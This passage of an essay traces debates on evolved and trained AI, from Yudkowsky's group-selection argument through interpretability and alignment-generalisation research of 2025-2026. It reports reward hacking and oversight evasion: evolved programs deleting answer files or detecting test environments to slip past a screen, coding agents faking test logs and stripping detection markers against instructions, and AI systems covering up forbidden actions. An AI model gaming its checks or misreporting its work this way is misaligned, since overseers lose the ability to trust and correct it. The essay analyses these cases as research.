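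Restraint can spread only if its benefits go mainly to others who carry the gene for it. Yudkowsky gives the condition as *C*/*B* < *F*<sub>ST</sub>. *C* is the fitness lost by the animal that holds back, *B* is the fitness its neighbours gain, and *F*<sub>ST</sub> measures how much more alike neighbours are genetically than animals picked at random. If a fox's restraint means one fewer surviving cub for itself and five more for its neighbours, *F*<sub>ST</sub> must exceed 0.2. For comparison, half-siblings have a relatedness of 0.25. In a simulation he cites, altruism that reduced fitness by 3 per cent survived alongside selfishness in groups of 25, but disappeared in groups of 50 or when the reduction was 6 per cent.

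In an experiment published in 1976, the biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection artificially. He founded groups of flour beetles with sixteen adults each and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next groups from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment, every group contributed equally to the next groups. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. The control groups also shrank, from more than 200 adults to about 50, so selection among the beetles within each group was already reducing their numbers.

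Yudkowsky writes that in the small groups the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". Wade's paper supports only part of this. Some of the populations selected for small size were more cannibalistic than the controls, but others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Wade reports no preference for female larvae. One of the later laboratory studies that Goodnight lists in *Multilevel selection* (2005), by Wade from 1980, did measure cannibalism, but Wade was studying how population structure affects its rate.

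The populations that laid fewer eggs are a problem for Yudkowsky's view that this kind of selection would obviously not produce restrained breeding, although they may simply have been less fertile, which is not quite restraint. But the actual result supports his wider argument at least as well as the result he described, because Wade applied one criterion and got several different traits. Wade could not have told from the number of adults alone which trait a population had.

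Group selection can also have good results. William Muir, an animal scientist at Purdue University, bred hens from the most productive cages rather than the most productive individual birds. Indiana University reports that by the sixth generation, deaths from aggressive pecking had fallen from 68 per cent to under 9 per cent, while egg production had more than doubled. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson contrasts this with breeding from the best layer in each cage, which also rewarded egg-laying but favoured hens that laid more by attacking their neighbours, so total production fell. An AI breeder who scored teams instead of individuals could likewise get much better or much worse behaviour, and might not know which before trying it.

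In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Barkley Rosser, the editor of the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, agreed that George Williams had rightly refuted Wynne-Edwards in 1966 but objected that the theory had advanced since then. He pointed to a January 2004 special issue of his journal in which mathematical geneticists set out when group selection does work. Yudkowsky replied that he had mentioned this revival in the essay. He wrote that nobody disputed that group selection was possible in principle, and that the open question was whether it is strong enough in nature to build complex adaptations that require large sacrifices from individuals.

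Goodnight found that every laboratory study in his review had produced a significant response to group selection, often far larger than classical models suggested. These results do not settle Yudkowsky's question about nature, but breeding AIs is more like the laboratory than like nature, because the breeder decides how to form the groups and which ones to copy.

### The lesson for AI

Rosser also found the word "tragedy" absurd, and asked who had died. Yudkowsky answered that he had "a unique professional perspective" on how tragic such thinking could be, which he paraphrased as expecting wonderful results from optimising for some criterion and getting cannibalism. He promised to explain in future posts. In the essay he says only that evolutionary biology is good training for thinking about "other weird mindish processes that do not work like you do". He does not argue, there or in the essay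 on evolution's slowness, that people would be unable to read an evolved AI's goals.

Yudkowsky made the connection to AI himself the following August, in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008). The essay returned to the biologists and asked why cannibalism had not occurred to them. A person whose tribe is running short of food might propose one child per couple, but would never think of having many children and eating the neighbours' daughters. Human brains search only for solutions that humans would like, whereas natural selection has no such preference. The biologists had started from an outcome they found attractive and then looked for reasons why selection would favour it.

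"There's a fairly heavy subtext here about Unfriendly AI," Yudkowsky added. When he told people that an AI would not necessarily work as they did, they kept their conclusion and offered a new reason why any AI would have to reach it. In the comments he was more direct, writing that vaguely optimistic arguments about how friendly someone's AI design would be "can be tossed out the window".

One commenter, J. Thomas, objected that Yudkowsky had himself been too optimistic, even about humans, because human societies facing scarcity had often enslaved their neighbours and prevented them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that cannibalism had not occurred to the group selectionists, not that no human would think of it. He added that people can project the habits of rich countries as easily as those of humans in general.

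This argument about forecasting applies to hand-written AIs as much as to evolved ones. It removes a bad reason for expecting an evolved AI to be friendly, but gives no independent reason to expect a hostile one. When another commenter asked how anyone could overcome such a bias, Yudkowsky pointed out that bridges stay up, and said the answer was to look for a mathematics of Friendly AI that gives precise predictions. He had no such mathematics for evolved minds, so his own claim of "impossible" relied mainly on the analogy with human evolution.

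## From evolved programs to trained networks, 2006 to 2026

In 2001 Yudkowsky had not presented opacity as a danger. Yudkowsky (2006) did so in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for a book on global catastrophes that appeared in 2008. In it he criticised methods that AI researchers were already using.

Yudkowsky objected to neural networks and evolutionary programming for different reasons. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable connection strengths, or weights. He called such networks "opaque" because the user "has no idea how the neural net is making its decisions", and he thought this would be hard to change. He objected to evolutionary programming because it is random and "does not precisely preserve the optimization target in the generated code". Evolved code mostly does what the programmer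 asked in the circumstances tested, but it "may also do something else on the side". This problem is closer to goal mismatch than to opacity. He considered it fatal because his Friendly AI would rewrite itself many times and had to keep exactly the same target each time.

The chapter also improves on Leitl's argument from undecidability. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but pointed out that engineers still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Someone who evolves a program gives up that choice. He wrote that one route to catastrophe was an "accretion of working algorithms" whose makers did not understand the combined system but believed it would be friendly anyway.

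A few years later, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky extended the criticism of opacity to evolved programs. They imagine a bank that uses a learning algorithm to approve mortgages. The bank hides applicants' race from the algorithm, yet approvals for black applicants keep falling. In a trial with ten equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts. If it is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it discriminates. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since written that some models cannot legally be used to assess mortgages because they are opaque and lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

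Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggested that AI based on probability theory would be easier to keep predictable than evolved AI, and acknowledged that this was "controversial". Today's leading systems are neural networks rather than either of these, so the 2006 charge of opacity applies directly to them.

### Reading neurons and reading goals

A neuron in such a network is a unit that combines many inputs into one number, and it "fires" when that number is far from zero. The attempt to interpret neurons looked close to hopeless in 2023, when an OpenAI project succeeded with about 1.7 per cent of them by its most generous measure. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

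In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had started the OpenAI project, counted each neuron's positive and negative firing separately. In one open language model, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron had developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90 per cent "a broad pointer", since the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak a firing is counted.

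*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, tested whether such descriptions predict anything. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another model was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made the neuron fire.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

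"Cannot easily be rendered unopaque" was therefore too pessimistic about the parts of a network, but understanding the parts may not reveal the network's goals. The breeder in the chess example knows what all twenty numbers mean and can still be surprised by how the program plays. A language model has far more parts, and larger models use more of them at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. No person can read descriptions of that many neurons for every word, so an AI has to do much of the reading, and people then have to trust that AI.

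A goal is also a pattern across situations. To learn whether a model would deceive its owners if it could get away with it, a researcher must know how thousands of readable neurons would combine in a situation that may never have arisen. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had said that safety requires verifying "what the system is trying to do", and a list of what each neuron does is not yet enough to verify this.

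The nearest thing to reading a goal comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, in which Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in the altered models. But the auditor had the original models for comparison, and if a goal formed gradually during a model's main training, there would be no clear point before it to compare against.

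Some leading interpretability teams have meanwhile narrowed their goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from explaining whole networks towards catching misbehaviour in current models. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading the models' output.

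### Evolved programs that gamed their tests

A long record of cases supports the charge against evolutionary programming that the code may do something else on the side. Lehman and colleagues collected many of them in 2018. In one, researchers used evolutionary search to repair faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in a file. One evolved program deleted the file and produced no output. The comparison found no difference, so the program got a perfect score.

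Another of their cases is relevant to the two screens that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to remove every mutation that made them copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he ran it alone in a test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. The programs evolved to use their speed-raising tricks at random, perhaps half the time, so some passed the test and later copied themselves faster. He finally solved the problem by measuring speed in the real environment instead of a separate test.

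None of these programs could form a plan. Mutation produced variants, and the screen determined which survived, as it would in Molloy's culling proposal. But the collection cannot show how common such failures are, because its contributors sent in their most surprising stories. The researchers also noticed what had happened in each case, which is easier with a short program than with a mind.

### Language models as the source of mutations

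In the systems of 2025, a language model replaced random mutation. Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. The language model reads some of the earlier high-scoring programs and proposes edits, the scoring program tests the results, and the best ones go into the next round.

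AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Leitl had said in 2000 that the essential first step was a mutation procedure that did not crash programs. A language model trained on a great deal of human code is such a procedure, and it did not have to be evolved.

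The developers also removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see what each contributed. Results got worse when they used only a smaller language model, which supports Yudkowsky's 2001 claim that more intelligence behind each change is worth the extra resources. They did not test his hypothetical budget, which would require a blind search using equal resources. Results also got worse when they removed the evolutionary part and had the model keep working from the original program. Yudkowsky had regarded directed evolution as something a clever AI would outgrow, but in 2025 the language model's proposals still worked better with selection than without it.

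The second system came closer to a seed AI. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent, a language model plus ordinary code that lets it edit files and run tests. The agent proposed changes to its own code, and the researchers kept an archive of versions from which new ones could branch. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the agent solved on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model itself never changed. Progress was slower when the researchers had a fixed agent propose the changes instead of having each version propose its own.

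Both systems exploited faults in their scoring. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to dozens of mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and they had to guard against solutions that exploited the scoring program. For example, the program might check a function only at certain points when the function had to be positive everywhere.

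In a more worrying example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run, and even produced fake logs. The researchers added markers to the real logs so that a checking program could detect the fabrication, then rewarded agents for avoiding it. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told the agent not to interfere with the check.

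In Yudkowsky's most hopeful scenario in 2001, a community of Friendly AIs screened their own mutations. This depended on the AIs wanting the screen to work, which intelligence alone does not ensure. In this case, the language model that proposed the changes helped to defeat the screen. The researchers caught the change because they had kept every version and could read the code. The model itself was trained by gradient descent, not evolved, and they could not have read it in the same way.

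### How gradient descent differs from evolution

Gradient descent uses calculus to determine how to change a network's weights. Suppose a tiny network has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. For an input of 2 the right answer is 6, but *w* starts at 1, so the output is 2. The loss measures how wrong the network is. Here it is the square of the error, (2*w* − 6)², which equals 16. The slope of the loss is 4(2*w* − 6) = −16, so raising *w* slightly will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the training program raises *w* by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. In a large language model, the program repeatedly does this for billions of weights at once, first to improve the model's predictions of text and later to make it give answers that earn high ratings.

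Evolutionary search has to guess which way to move each weight and then test the guess, but it is still related to gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam et al., 2021) proved that when mutations are very small, mutating a network and keeping the improvements is equivalent on average to gradient descent with random noise added. Both methods adjust the weights according to a score, without examining the network's goals.

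In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on this resemblance. They say companies grow AIs instead of crafting them, because engineers understand the training procedure but not the billions of numbers it produces. They cite the human taste for energy-rich food, which led people to invent sweeteners with no energy in them, such as sucralose. Nobody who knew only the selection criterion could have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained superintelligence to have preferences just as strange, and to satisfy them in ways that people would not survive.

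### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had rejected the comparison two years earlier in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is the hypothesis that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. Pope argued that evolution trained human minds only indirectly, by shaping the process, including the brain's basic rewards, through which each person learns within a lifetime. A generation of 25 years contains one round of selection but about 790 million seconds of learning. Nearly all of that learning was lost at death, apart from what culture preserved. Pope attributed the sudden rise in human abilities to culture beginning to save what had previously been lost. He saw no such loss to eliminate in AI training, since each step adjusts the same network that people will use.

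He made a related point about goals. People who love ice cream have eaten it and found it rewarding, so their brains learned from modern experience rather than finishing their training on the savannah, before ice cream existed. A developer who doesn't want a model to like ice cream can simply not reward it for eating ice cream.

Pope is right that human history is weak evidence about how suddenly AI abilities will grow. Steven Byrnes replied in a 2025 review of the debate that the feature to worry about is open-ended learning without a teacher, which humans can do and AI companies want their systems to do. An AI that kept making discoveries after its training would keep meeting situations in which its developers had never rewarded or punished it.

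The best answer to Pope about goals comes from an experiment that did not use evolution. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a simple video game in which reaching a coin ended the level with a reward. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the network often ran past it to the right-hand end. They had adjusted the network directly, as Pope describes, but it still learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin was at the far right.

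The experiment also supports Pope, because placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels largely fixed the problem. His advice to change the rewards or the examples works when developers know which coincidence to break and can create a case that breaks it, as they could by moving the coin. But they cannot safely give an AI real power over its makers to see what it does.

### Selection by people

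The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise a different objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They compare AI development with domestication, in which people choose the parents and can favour docility and obedience. They argue that selection by people need not make AIs selfish, even in a ruthless market. They agree that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

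This is a good reply to the claim that AIs will acquire animal drives for survival and dominance, a claim Yudkowsky had also rejected in 2001. It is a much weaker reply to the concern about goal mismatch, because a breeder with foresight still rewards only what the breeder can observe. Pug breeders selected for flat faces and also got dogs that struggle to breathe. That problem is easy to notice, but a fault in an AI's goals may have no outward sign until the AI has a chance to act on it. Domestication also took many generations, and dogs could not stop their owners from breeding better ones.

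### How far trained values carry over

By 2026 researchers could train a network to behave well in one setting and check how it behaved in another, so they no longer had to rely on analogies with animals.

*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports experiments on older versions of the company's model, Claude, which sometimes misbehaved in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Yudkowsky would have predicted this pattern, in which the network satisfies the criterion without acquiring the disposition behind it. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked much better. It reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about the company's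 constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

Human evolution involved nothing like this, since natural selection could not explain to anyone why fitness mattered. A language model learns a great deal about human ethics from text before its alignment training starts, so the training can build on concepts the model already has. In this respect the model is more like the AI in the 2001 chess tournament than like an ancestral brain.

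Lindsey was less encouraging in December. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, had directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey gave a brief judgement in a statement of research priorities, whereas Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled experiments. But his judgement is more recent and covers a wider range of behaviour than one test of fictional dilemmas.

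The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that good behaviour can generalise well beyond the training examples if the training conveys reasons, and their direct training failed in the way Lindsey describes. Together the accounts count against the view that a trained network's values bear no useful relation to what its trainers wanted. They give no assurance about an AI much more capable than its trainers, the case that concerns Yudkowsky and Soares. evhub (2025) took much the same position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calling most current language models "pretty well aligned" while remaining very worried about future ones.
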